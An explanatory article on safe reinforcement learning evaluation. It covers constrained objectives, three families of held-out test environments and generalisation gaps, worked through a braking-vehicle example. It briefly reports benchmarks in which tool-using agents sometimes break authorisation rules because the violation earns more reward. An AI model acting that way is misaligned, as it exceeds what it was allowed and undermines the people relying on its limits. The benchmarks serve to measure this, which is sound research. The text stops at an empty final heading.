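# Held-out test environments for safe reinforcement learning: nominal, boundary-critical and shifted families

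## Safe reinforcement learning and the purpose of held-out environments

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. A run from a starting state to a finish is called an episode. Over thousands or millions of episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward. Most of this training happens in simulators, where a crash does no damage.

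Safe reinforcement learning trains policies to respect safety limits as well as earn reward, for uses where mistakes would do damage, such as vehicles, robots and insulin dosing. A policy can respect its limits in every training environment and break them in a new one, without any sign of this in the training record. Testers look for such failures in held-out environments, which played no part in producing the policy. If these environments are not divided into groups, the test gives little more than an overall pass rate, which does not separate the different reasons policies fail.

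### The constrained objective

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard argument against simply subtracting points from the reward for dangerous behaviour. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The designer cannot calculate before training which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. Ray, Achiam and Amodei therefore proposed keeping the reward, which measures the task, separate from a cost, which records harm or rule-breaking at each step. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. A human then sets a budget $d$, the total cost allowed per episode.

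The model that combines these is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. With $r_t$ for the reward and $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$ of an episode that lasts until step $T$, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

Some papers multiply later terms by a discount factor, which makes distant costs count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over everything random in an episode: the starting state, how the environment responds and which actions the policy picks. The constraint limits only this average.

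A policy can meet a limit on average damage and still exceed that limit in many episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem. At each step the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. Suppose the limit on expected damage is 5. An optimal policy under that limit goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, and its average damage is exactly 5. But one episode in six has no damage, about a third have more than 5, and more than one in eight have over twice the limit. Another policy, which always goes left five times and then right, has the same average reward and damage but never exceeds 5. The CMDP constraint does not distinguish between these policies because it limits only expected damage.

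Stricter constraints exist. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one that requires total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, so that the second policy would pass and the first would not. Between the two lies a limit on the chance that anything unsafe happens in an episode, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how a cumulative cost can enforce it. Let $\delta$ be the largest acceptable chance. Charge $1-\delta/(T+1)$ for each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ for each safe one, and keep the expected total at or below zero. Over $T+1$ steps this forces the expected number of unsafe steps down to $\delta$ or less, and the chance of at least one unsafe step can never be larger than the expected number of them. (With discounting there is a small error, which vanishes as the discount factor approaches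 1.)

A policy that meets the cumulative limit also meets the limit on the chance of harm, but the reverse is not always true. For example, a policy might have a 1% chance of taking 100 unsafe steps in an episode and otherwise take none. It meets a 1% limit on the chance of harm, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, a hundred times the cumulative limit of 0.01.

The plain CMDP constrains single episodes in one case. If cost is never negative and the budget is zero, the average cost can meet the budget only if almost every episode has zero cost. This guarantee applies to the true average, but a training algorithm estimates that average from a finite sample of episodes, which is likely to miss rare accidents.

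Even so, the expected-cost version is the most widely adopted, according to Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), who use it in their benchmark, *CRAX*. They average cost over 128 evaluation episodes and count a policy as safe when the average stays below 25. A policy with no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth would average 20 and count as safe.

### Contexts, families and what "held-out" requires

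A second limitation of the average in the CMDP is that it covers only the environments the designer chose for training. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting guarantees "distribution-dependent". In their diabetes simulator, policies that were safe on the training patients often became unsafe on unseen ones.

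Stating this precisely requires adding a context to the model, meaning the parameters that fix one particular environment, such as its layout, friction, sensor noise or patient physiology. In the usual formulation, given by Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the states and actions stay the same across contexts, while the dynamics, the reward and the distribution of starting states may depend on the context. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual timing, in which the simulator draws a context at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the end. Often the agent cannot observe the context directly. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, the agent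 has to infer gravity or friction from the effects of its actions.

A context can be a list of physical quantities or just a number that seeds a level generator. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe both kinds. In Procgen, a suite of video games, a seed determines the whole level, and the standard protocol trains on 200 levels and then tests on the full range. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of movement tasks with visual clutter, the parameters govern things like object colours and camera angle. (A warning for anyone who goes on to read these papers: Kirk and colleagues use "CMDP" for the *contextual* model. Here it always means the constrained one.)

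An environment family is a probability distribution over contexts and starting states. Write $F$ for a family, $z$ for a context and $s_0$ for a starting state. The expected cost of a policy on that family is

$$J_C(\pi, F) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,\,s_0)\sim F}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t \,\Big|\, z, s_0\right]\right].$$

Training tries to achieve $J_C(\pi, F_{\text{train}}) \le d$, but meeting this constraint guarantees almost nothing about the expected cost on another family $F'$. If total cost per episode can be anything from 0 to $C_{\max}$, the two expected costs differ by at most $C_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the families, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. With 1,000 steps and a cost of up to 1 per step, a distance of only 0.1 allows the expected cost to change by 100, against a budget of 25. This bound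 is too loose to certify a policy, so evaluators have to run the policy on $F'$ and measure its cost.

The count is meaningful only if the tests are held out, meaning that nobody used them for training, tuning or choosing between policies. The research literature mostly stresses keeping them out of training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) requires the training and test contexts to be disjoint sets and allows no fine-tuning at test time. The *RL Environments* documentation for MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assembles random maps from road blocks, recommends training on one set of scenarios and testing on another. Disjoint sets are easy to arrange, and when parameters are continuous, a fresh draw is almost certain to be new.

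People break the third condition more easily, often without noticing. Suppose a team trains ten policies, each with a true collision rate of 5%, runs all ten on 100 test environments and keeps the one with the fewest collisions. The winner will usually show two collisions or fewer, even though it is no better than the others. The team selected it for a result that was low by chance, so they need to test it on a new set of environments to estimate its true collision rate.

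### Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the published evidence comes from one family of simulated robot tasks, *Safety-Gymnasium*. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built it as a successor to Safety Gym, the suite that Ray and colleagues had released with their proposal. Small robots steer to goals, press buttons, push boxes or run, and incur cost for entering hazard zones, hitting objects or exceeding a speed limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues used a cost budget of 25 in their experiments.

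In the speed-limit tasks, each step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1. With a four-legged robot, PPO, a common training algorithm that ignores cost, averaged about 944 per episode, while all eight single-robot algorithms with a safety constraint averaged under 25. In a navigation task with a simple wheeled robot and eight hazards, only four of the eight algorithms averaged under 25. The other four missed the constraint even though the test layouts came from the same random generator as the training layouts.

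According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the generator draws the positions and rotations of the robot and the objects uniformly at random. Positions fall in a square that runs from −1.5 to 1.5 on each axis at level 1 and from −2 to 2 at level 2. The number of hazards is fixed within each level. The page lists no variation in the robot's mass, motors or sensors, or in the floor's friction. Success on thousands of these layouts therefore shows only that a policy can handle rearranged objects. The layouts are also not strictly held out. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that they did not divide them into training and test sets, though their tools allow a user to do so.

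### A braking vehicle

Robot suites are too complicated to work through by hand, so a much smaller problem will serve as the running example. A vehicle cruises at speed $v$ towards an obstacle at distance $d_0$, and it can brake at up to $a$ metres per second squared. Reward is progress along the road. Hitting the obstacle costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the budget is 0, so a collision is a violation. In the terms above, $a$ is the context, while $v$ and $d_0$ fix the starting state. The training family draws all three uniformly and independently:

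| Quantity | Training range |
|---|---|
| Speed $v$ | 10 to 20 m/s |
| Distance to obstacle $d_0$ | 40 to 80 m |
| Maximum braking $a$ | 6 to 8 m/s² |

A vehicle that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$ takes $v/a$ seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so its stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$. The worst combination in training is a speed of 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 33.3 metres. The nearest obstacle is 40 metres away. Every training episode therefore starts with at least 6.7 metres to spare, and about 43 metres on average, so a policy can avoid every collision in training.

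The reward for progress favours late braking. Suppose the policy cannot measure the braking deceleration $a$ and has learned the latest braking rule that is safe throughout training. It starts braking when the remaining distance equals $v^2/12$, which is the stopping distance for the weakest brakes in training, $a = 6$ m/s². At 20 m/s, it starts braking 33.3 metres from the obstacle. It stops 8.3 metres short if $a = 8$ m/s² and just in time if $a = 6$ m/s².

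On a wet road where $a$ is 4, with the obstacle 60 metres ahead, the policy needs 50 metres to stop, so it could stop in time. But it waits until the obstacle is 33.3 metres away to brake, as usual, and hits it at about 11.5 m/s. The policy still satisfies the CMDP's constraint, because the constraint held on the training family, which did not include the wet road.

### Three families of test

That collision came from a change in the brakes. Other policies would hit the obstacle on a dry road, in conditions much like those of training, because they had overfitted the training cases. Others would drive well until they had very little room, then brake slightly too late. The collision looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, so it helps to sort the tests beforehand by the type of failure they test for.

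The nominal family consists of environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, here with new values of $v$, $d_0$ and $a$ from the ranges in the table. It tests whether the policy stays safe in ordinary cases it was not trained on.

Tests in the boundary-critical family start with a small but non-negative safety margin. For example, a vehicle might be travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 35 metres away, where braking immediately at 6 m/s² would stop it with 1.7 metres to spare. These tests measure whether the policy acts correctly when little room remains before harm becomes unavoidable.

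The shifted family draws its contexts from a distribution that differs from training in a specified way, such as a wet road with $a$ between 4 and 5. It tests whether the policy stays safe under that change.

These names are a working classification, and papers use different terms for the same things. Kirk and colleagues call nominal environments "IID" (independent and identically distributed) and shifted ones "OOD" (out of distribution). Ndir and colleagues separate "interpolation", where the test contexts lie within the limits of the training contexts, from "extrapolation", where they lie outside. This distinction matches nominal and shifted only roughly. If every test vehicle had brakes of exactly 6, each context would lie within the training range, but the tests would come from a different distribution. Terms for boundary-critical tests are even less precise. People who test driving software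 are more likely to say "safety-critical scenario" or "edge case", and these terms often cover rare and strange situations as well as ones with a tight safety margin.

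## How each test family is defined relative to training

The labels "nominal", "boundary-critical" and "shifted" describe how a test relates to training, so they are well defined only when the training distribution is specified. A wet road is a shifted test for a policy trained only on dry roads, but a nominal one for a policy trained in all weather. Writing the families as distributions makes this dependence explicit and shows where the informal descriptions fail.

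### The three distributions

Let $q$ be the training distribution over pairs of a context $z$ and a starting state $s_0$, and let $D$ be the set of pairs that training actually used. The nominal family is

$$F_{\text{nom}} = q\big(\,\cdot \mid (z, s_0) \notin D\,\big).$$

The tester draws environments from the training generator and discards any that the policy has already trained on. This exclusion matters mainly for level generators with numbered seeds, which can produce the same level twice.

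The difficulty of a nominal test depends on the size of $D$. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* counts test contexts as in-distribution whenever they come from the same distribution as the training contexts, even if no policy could have reached their states during training. With few training contexts, such tests can look very different from anything the policy has encountered. The paper gives the example of a small grid with four training contexts, each with its own background colour and starting position. An agent that trains only on the best routes can learn to choose its move by colour alone, but that rule doesn't specify a move for a new colour such as white.

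The boundary-critical family needs a function $m(z, s)$ that gives the safety margin of state $s$ in context $z$. For the vehicle, this is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, $m = d_0 - v^2/(2a)$. With a small threshold $\varepsilon$, the natural definition is

$$F_{\text{crit}} = q\big(\,\cdot \mid 0 \le m(z, s_0) \le \varepsilon\,\big).$$

This definition fails for the braking vehicle. Every training start leaves at least 6.7 metres to spare, so if $\varepsilon$ is 2 metres, $q$ contains no starts with a margin that small and the conditional distribution is undefined. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 10 metres barely helps, because only about one training start in 2,200 has a margin within that limit. A set of 1,000 nominal tests would probably contain none.

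The tester can avoid this problem by conditioning on states that can occur at any point in a training episode, not only at its start. The tester draws the context from $q$ as before, then picks a state that some policy could reach in that environment and whose margin is between 0 and $\varepsilon$. The distribution $q$ does not determine the probabilities of these states, so the tester has to choose them, for instance by drawing the margin uniformly. For the vehicle, the tester draws the speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ from their training ranges, draws the margin $m$ between 0 and 2 metres, and places the obstacle at $v^2/(2a) + m$. The obstacles are then about 6 to 35 metres away, whereas training episodes start with the obstacle at least 40 metres away.

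A vehicle that starts at 20 m/s, with brakes of 8 m/s² and an obstacle 26 metres ahead, needs 25 metres to stop and so has one metre to spare. No training episode starts there, but training may well have passed through that state, because an early policy that had not yet learned to brake would have crossed the 26-metre mark at full speed before colliding. The finished policy brakes at 33.3 metres and has slowed to about 16.8 m/s by that mark. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such states "off-policy", meaning that another policy could reach them but the one under test does not. They warn that an evaluator who has the training environment but no record of the training episodes cannot tell whether the agent visited these states while learning. This uncertainty is tolerable in a boundary-critical test, which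 is meant to vary the safety margin rather than the novelty of the state, but it is a good reason to keep the training logs.

A start at 26 metres can also distinguish policies that look identical in ordinary episodes. A policy that brakes whenever the remaining distance is at or below $v^2/12$ stops with a metre to spare. One that brakes only when it crosses that distance drives into the obstacle, because it starts the test already inside it.

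For the shifted family, write the context as a list of coordinates and let $j$ be the one that changes. The tester draws

$$z_j \sim q'_j, \qquad z_{-j} \sim q_{-j}, \qquad \text{then } s_0 \text{ so that } m(z, s_0) \sim \mu,$$

where $q'_j$ is the new distribution for coordinate $j$, $z_{-j}$ stands for all the other coordinates, and $\mu$ is a distribution of margins that the nominal tests used for comparison share. This assumes that the coordinates vary independently in training. If they do not (heavier vehicles might have weaker brakes), the tester has to say whether the dependence carries over.

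Changing one coordinate at a time is common enough. Ndir and colleagues varied the pendulum's length in one task, the mass of a four-legged robot's torso in another, and the time between states in a pole-balancing task. But papers often name the shift only loosely. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five components that can change:

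- the distribution of starting states
- the mechanism that turns states into observations
- the implementation of the policy, such as its numerical precision
- the dynamics
- the reward

A full description of a shift specifies which of these changed and whether the change happened between training and testing, during the interaction, or both. They hold that strong performance under one shift does not establish robustness under any other.

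The paper also gives an example of why a test family should be described by the generator's settings rather than by what the agent sees. An agent starts on the left side of a scene with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. If that probability drops to 0.3 and the camera also starts mirroring the picture, the agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. A tester who compared only the first observations would miss both changes.

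A safety test can change anything except its definition of harm. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, keeps its safety specifications constant while it alters the target's appearance, the wording of the instruction, the object's location or the background. No single alteration was the worst for every policy, which a single score for "shifted" tests would have hidden. Changes to the background and the target hurt one policy most, while a rephrased instruction left another with almost no safe completions.

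### How a shift moves the boundary

The shifted family includes a condition on margins because changing the context can change how much room there is. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. With brakes of 8 m/s² it stops in 25 metres and has 15 to spare. Cut the brakes to 4 m/s² and the stopping distance becomes 50 metres, so the same start is now 10 metres short and no policy can pass it. (How to find such impossible tests and what to do with them is a subject of its own.)

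Milder shifts cause a subtler problem. With brakes of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is exactly 40 metres and the margin is zero. A collision from that start might mean that the policy cannot handle unfamiliar brakes, or that it reacts a fraction late when there is no room at all. The general formula for the change in margin when braking goes from $a$ to $a'$ is

$$\Delta m = -\frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a'} - \frac{1}{a}\right).$$

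Stopping distance grows with $v^2$, so cutting the braking deceleration from 8 to 4 m/s² adds 6.25 metres at 10 m/s and 25 metres at 20 m/s. An unmatched shift therefore removes four times as much stopping margin from the fast starts as from the slow ones, which unintentionally changes the mix of easy and hard tests.

To restore the 15-metre margin with brakes of 4, the tester has to move the obstacle back from 40 to 65 metres. This departs from the rule of changing only one coordinate, but the tester cannot hold both the distance and the margin fixed, and 65 metres still occurs in training. Some margins cannot be matched within the training range. A start at 80 metres with brakes of 8 has a margin of 55 metres, and matching it with brakes of 4 would take a start at 105 metres, well beyond that range. The simplest remedy is to compare only margins that both conditions can produce at distances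 that occur in training. At 20 m/s these margins run from 15 to 30 metres, with obstacles at 40 to 55 metres for the strong brakes and at 65 to 80 metres for the weak ones.

The matching makes it possible to attribute the late-braking policy's collisions to the brakes. On these starts, the policy never hits the obstacle with brakes of 8 and always hits it with brakes of 4, even with 30 metres to spare. Lack of room cannot explain this difference, and all the distances are familiar.

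The tester must compute margins from the test's own dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) examines a shield that predicts safety with a model of the nominal dynamics. Under large changes, the shield either became too cautious or missed imminent failures. During part of one episode, the model predicted that a safety score would fall to about 0.5, while the true value stayed close to 1. A tester who computed margins with the training brakes would make the same kind of mistake and record the impossible start at 40 metres as having a 15-metre margin.

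### Novelty and margin as separate axes

A test's novelty and its danger can change independently, so unfamiliar tests and dangerous tests should not be grouped together as "hard" tests. Painting the obstacle a colour that never appeared in training makes the test more novel but leaves the stopping distance unchanged. Moving a familiar obstacle from 60 metres away to 26 reduces the stopping margin from 35 metres to 1, although nothing about the vehicle or the road is new.

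Witty and colleagues found a clear case of novelty without added difficulty in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns reward for covering each line segment of a board. They filled in one segment before the game began, creating an exact state that the agent could never have met in training. The game was no harder, since the player was at least as close to finishing the level as before, but the trained agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

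Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of test. The examples all have the vehicle travelling at 20 m/s:

| | Ample margin | Small margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar conditions** | Nominal: brakes of 8 m/s², obstacle at 60 m, 35 m to spare | Boundary-critical: brakes of 8 m/s², obstacle at 26 m, 1 m to spare |
| **New conditions** | Shifted: brakes of 4 m/s², obstacle at 80 m, 30 m to spare | New and near the boundary: brakes of 4 m/s², obstacle at 51 m, 1 m to spare |

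A competent policy keeps away from the boundary, so states with small margins are bound to be somewhat unfamiliar to it, and no test design removes this effect entirely. The tester can still draw the contexts from $q$, so that the brakes, the sensors and the road are all familiar, and use the training logs to see how often training came near such states. The axes are therefore separate but not fully independent.

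None of the three families covers the cell that combines new conditions with a small margin. Many real accidents probably fall there, such as when a pedestrian steps out on a wet road. *Guardian* (2025), a method for safe exploration, includes an evaluation of this sort. It replays critical states with boundaries the policy has not seen before, varies the margin to see how often the policy decides correctly, and then runs full episodes until the first violation. The median time to that violation was 9,634 steps, against 4,156 for the best competing method. Such results are useful for ranking methods, but a failure in this cell is hard to diagnose because the novelty, the small margin, or only the combination of the two could be responsible. The cell is therefore better suited to a demanding final test than to early testing.

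A single collision rate for a test set that mixes families can hide where a policy fails. Suppose that half of the tests are shifted and half are boundary-critical. Policy A collides in 2% of the shifted tests and 18% of the boundary-critical ones, and policy B does the reverse. Both collide in 10% of tests overall. A needs practice close to obstacles and B needs training with more varied brakes, but the overall rate doesn't show this. The rate also depends on how many tests come from each family. If 80% of the tests were shifted, A would collide in 5.2% of tests and B in 14.8%, so A would look almost three times as safe although neither policy had changed.

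Some test sets mix the families. For one robot task, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) puts new camera views and near-boundary block stacks into a single out-of-distribution set. A tester who records the context and margin of every test can sort the results afterwards. Matched tests are better still. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that use software tools, starts from a harmful task and builds several related versions with the same tools and environment. This shows whether an agent follows the real limit on its actions or only reacts to alarming surface features. For the vehicle, a tester could generate four tests from each random seed, one for each cell of the table, so that they differ as little as possible outside the two axes.

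### How the families fit existing protocols

The most widely used scheme for classifying held-out tests, from Kirk and colleagues, depends on how much control the tester has. If a level generator accepts only a seed, the only real choice is how many levels to train on: one, a small set, or nearly all of them with a few held back. They think the last option tests for little beyond memorisation, but they would still make it the default in reinforcement learning, where researchers have commonly tested policies in the same environment they trained them in.

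An environment with adjustable parameters allows finer distinctions. In their example, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. Friction of 0.5 with gravity of 1 is interpolation, because training covered it. When both are 0.5, each value is familiar but the pair is not, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Friction of 0.2 is extrapolation, since training never went that low. For the braking vehicle, the equivalents are:

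| Protocol | Braking example | Family |
|---|---|---|
| New samples | New draws of speed, distance and brakes from the training distribution | Nominal |
| Interpolation | Brakes of 7 m/s², after training on 6 to 6.5 and 7.5 to 8 | Shifted |
| New combination | High speed with weak brakes, after training on each but never on both | Shifted |
| Extrapolation | Brakes of 4 to 5 m/s² | Shifted |

The boundary-critical family has no row of its own because the scheme sorts tests by context and does not account for the margin. A boundary-critical test uses newly sampled contexts, but its starting distances lie outside the range of training starts.

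Kirk and colleagues also rank the tests by expected difficulty. Interpolating a quantity with a natural order, such as friction, is probably the easiest. New combinations involving categories, such as types of obstacle, come next, followed by extrapolating an ordered quantity. A category that training never included is the hardest. More training contexts make any of these tests easier, and each additional quantity that goes beyond its training range makes the test harder. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly without built-in prior knowledge or a way to adapt during the episode.

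This order comes from reasoning about generalisation rather than from measured collision rates, and exceptions are easy to find for safety. Brakes that decelerate the vehicle at 10 m/s² are an extrapolation, yet they make it safer. At 20 m/s it stops in 20 metres, so the late-braking policy that fails on the wet road stops 13.3 metres short of the obstacle. Whether a change makes the task easier or harder matters as much as its distance from training. The survey warns that a test set from a different distribution may simply be easier or harder than the training set, in which case equal scores do not prove that a policy generalises. Witty and colleagues dealt with this by training separate benchmark agents on each test condition to show what score was attainable there.

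Testing new combinations requires similar care. In the braking example, training draws speed and brakes independently, so every pair within the ranges can occur. To test a new combination, the team would have to exclude it from training, perhaps speeds above 18 m/s with brakes below 6.5 m/s². Those vehicles need 25 to 33 metres to stop, compared with a training average of about 17, so they would also have less room to spare unless the tester matches the margins.

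### What to hold out

The protocols describe where a test lies relative to training. To create the test, the team must keep something out of training, which it can do at four levels.

An **instance** is one particular environment, such as one layout or one patient. Training loses nothing when an instance is held out, because the generator can always produce another. A held-out **value** is a setting or band of settings that training skips, such as brakes of 6.5 to 7.5. To hold out a **combination**, the training generator must link two parameters that it would otherwise draw separately. The broadest thing to hold out is a whole **type** of task. Kwon and colleagues built a diabetes simulator that covers three age groups and three types of diabetes. In a simulator like theirs, one more adult patient would be an instance, and leaving out all the children would hold out a type.

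Researchers disagree about where the nominal family ends. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests simulated robots on target speeds withheld from training and counts this as in-distribution, because the speeds are only new settings of a familiar task. It reserves "out-of-distribution" for environments in which goals and obstacles cluster near the centre during training and near the edges during evaluation. It argues that a policy may solve a withheld goal by interpolating between nearby goals it trained on. By the definitions above, the speed tests are nominal if the team withheld a random subset of the training range and mildly shifted if it withheld an entire band, though in both cases the width of the gap is more informative than the label.

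Holding out a type is the most realistic option and the hardest to interpret. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses motorway merging as its main driving task and holds out a highway, an intersection and a racetrack. A safety layer reduced collisions on all three layouts, but by different amounts. The paper presents this as a stress test and doesn't claim universal transfer. That caution is justified because an intersection differs from a merge in its geometry, its traffic and the room available to brake. No single coordinate describes the shift, and there is no obvious way to match the margins.

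A project from outside safety shows how much the level at which test material is held out can matter. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026) trained a model to improve web pages. On new instances of the tasks it had practised, the trained model's quality score was 0.795, against 0.630 for the untrained model. On a test set with a family of tasks, two kinds of planted defect and an industry that were all held out from training, the trained model scored 0.700 and the untrained model 0.598, so the trained model kept 62% of its advantage. The untrained model's lower score on this set suggests that part of the drop reflects harder tasks rather than a failure to generalise. The set also combined three kinds of novelty, so the overall score isn't enough to tell which one lowered performance most.

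### The order of work

The safest order is to fix the ranges, generate the tests, check them, seal them and only then train.

Fixing the ranges means writing down $q$, the replacement $q'_j$ for each shift, the threshold $\varepsilon$, the number of tests and the result that will count as a pass. Choubey and colleagues fixed seven success criteria before their experiments. They missed one and only just met another, with a win rate of 0.600 against a required 0.60. A pass that narrow would be weak evidence if they had picked the threshold afterwards.

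The tester then generates the tests from seeds that training will never use and checks that each one can be both passed and failed. If an obstacle is too far away for the vehicle to reach within the episode, for example, the vehicle cannot fail. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with authorisation rules, verifies both conditions. Every task has a confirmed way to finish the work within the rules and a violation that earns more reward than any compliant solution could. In one set of 64 attempts, a policy with safety training finished safely 57 times and a policy trained only on the task 34 times. Both completed all of the work in every attempt, so the difference comes from violations rather than ability.

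Checks on a generator can miss violations. Choubey and colleagues required that an untouched page earn a reward of at most 0.4, so that a policy could not score well by doing nothing. When the rewards were later measured, three task families exceeded this limit, and the held-out family was the highest at 0.48.

Sealing means storing the tests where neither the training code nor the people tuning it can use them, and logging every time someone runs them. The policy's inputs should not reveal which family a test belongs to; *AgentBoundary* hides its category labels from the agent under test. If the team adds tests later, it should report the new batch separately, as *Shortcuts and Boundaries* does with its original sets of eight tasks and its later sets of 32.

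Training comes last because a team that has seen its policy fail on wet roads will find it hard to choose the wet-road test range impartially. It may choose a range that avoids the failure, or it may train on wet roads to fix it. Training on wet roads is often sensible, but it changes $q$, so the sealed wet-road tests are no longer shifted tests. Some training methods change $q$ automatically. For example, automatic domain randomisation, described by Kirk and colleagues, adjusts the range of training environments to the agent's current performance. With such a method, the team has to set outer limits in advance, log the environments used in training, and confirm afterwards that each shifted test still lies outside their range.

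## Nominal tests on unseen environments from the training distribution

A policy that does worse on nominal tests than in training has learned something specific to its training environments, because both sets of environments come from the same distribution. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts experiments that found overfitting even when the dynamics stayed the same and randomly sampled starting states were split between training and testing. The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, the difference between a policy's results on its training environments and its results on new ones.

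### Separate gaps for reward and cost

Safe reinforcement learning needs two gaps. With $D$ for the training environments, $J_R$ for average total reward and $J_C$ for average total cost,

$$G_R = J_R(\pi, D) - J_R(\pi, F_{\text{nom}}), \qquad G_C = J_C(\pi, F_{\text{nom}}) - J_C(\pi, D).$$

Both gaps are positive when the policy does worse on new environments, but one can be positive without the other. Suppose the braking vehicle never collides in training and collides in 3% of new environments. The cost gap is 0.03, which is a failure when the budget is 0. But reward counts metres of progress, and a vehicle that hits the obstacle travels slightly farther than one that stops short of it. The reward gap is therefore about zero or even negative, and anyone watching only the reward would think the policy generalised perfectly. Conversely, a policy that stops after ten metres whenever a layout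 looks unfamiliar has a large reward gap and no cost gap.

A small gap doesn't by itself show that a policy is good. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), who introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of their games show a small gap only because the agents play badly on both training and test levels. Similarly, a policy whose cost averages 60 in training and 61 on new environments has a gap of 1 but is far over a budget of 25. The sum $J_C(\pi, D) + G_C$ has to stay within the budget.

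Constrained training tends to leave little room for a cost gap between training and test environments. In the easiest version of CRAX's goal-reaching task, Tomilin and colleagues found that five of the seven safe algorithms finished with an average cost between 24.8 and 25.2, against a budget of 25. This is intended, since unused budget often means lost reward. But a policy that close to the limit in training becomes unsafe if its cost is one unit higher in testing. A one-unit drop in reward would hardly matter, because reward has no such threshold.

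Measuring either gap requires running the finished policy on both sets of environments in the same way. Training logs are a poor substitute because they mix results from successive policies, often with random exploration and sometimes with a modified reward. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added a reward bonus from a model that scores images of the scene. One group of their policies had a logged return of about 31.8 late in training but earned 0.06 on the environment's own reward. The difference between these two figures is large but has little to do with overfitting.

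### The number and variety of training environments

CoinRun provides the clearest measurements of how the reward gap shrinks as training environments are added. In this platform game, a character runs from the left of a level to a coin on the right and dies if it touches an obstacle. Only the coin earns reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Each result averages 10,000 episodes per agent over five training runs. These are the figures for the better of their two main network designs:

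| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, new levels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 33 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 13 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 2 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | under 1 |

The success rate on the training levels barely changes, so it doesn't predict how the agent will do on unseen levels. The number of levels needed also depends on the network and the game. With 4,000 levels, a simpler network still had a gap of 12 points. In randomly generated mazes, the gap was 24 points at 1,000 levels and closed only at around 128,000. Across Procgen's 16 games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), training sets in this field are typically orders of magnitude smaller than those in standard supervised learning.

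A large training set doesn't help much if the agent keeps seeing the same small part of it. In one Procgen experiment, every episode began at the first level of a fixed, endless sequence and moved on only when the agent finished a level. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level. They looked competent on the early levels, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. *MetaDrive* (2021) reports that larger training sets and more diverse ones both improved results in unseen driving scenes. Variety can also come from within an episode. On CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved results on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting did, probably because the agent had to recover from positions it would otherwise have avoided.

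All these CoinRun and Procgen results concern reward. An agent that dies on an obstacle and one that runs out of time both fail to reach the coin, so the success rate can't show how much of the gap comes from harmful failures.

### Kenton and colleagues' experiments

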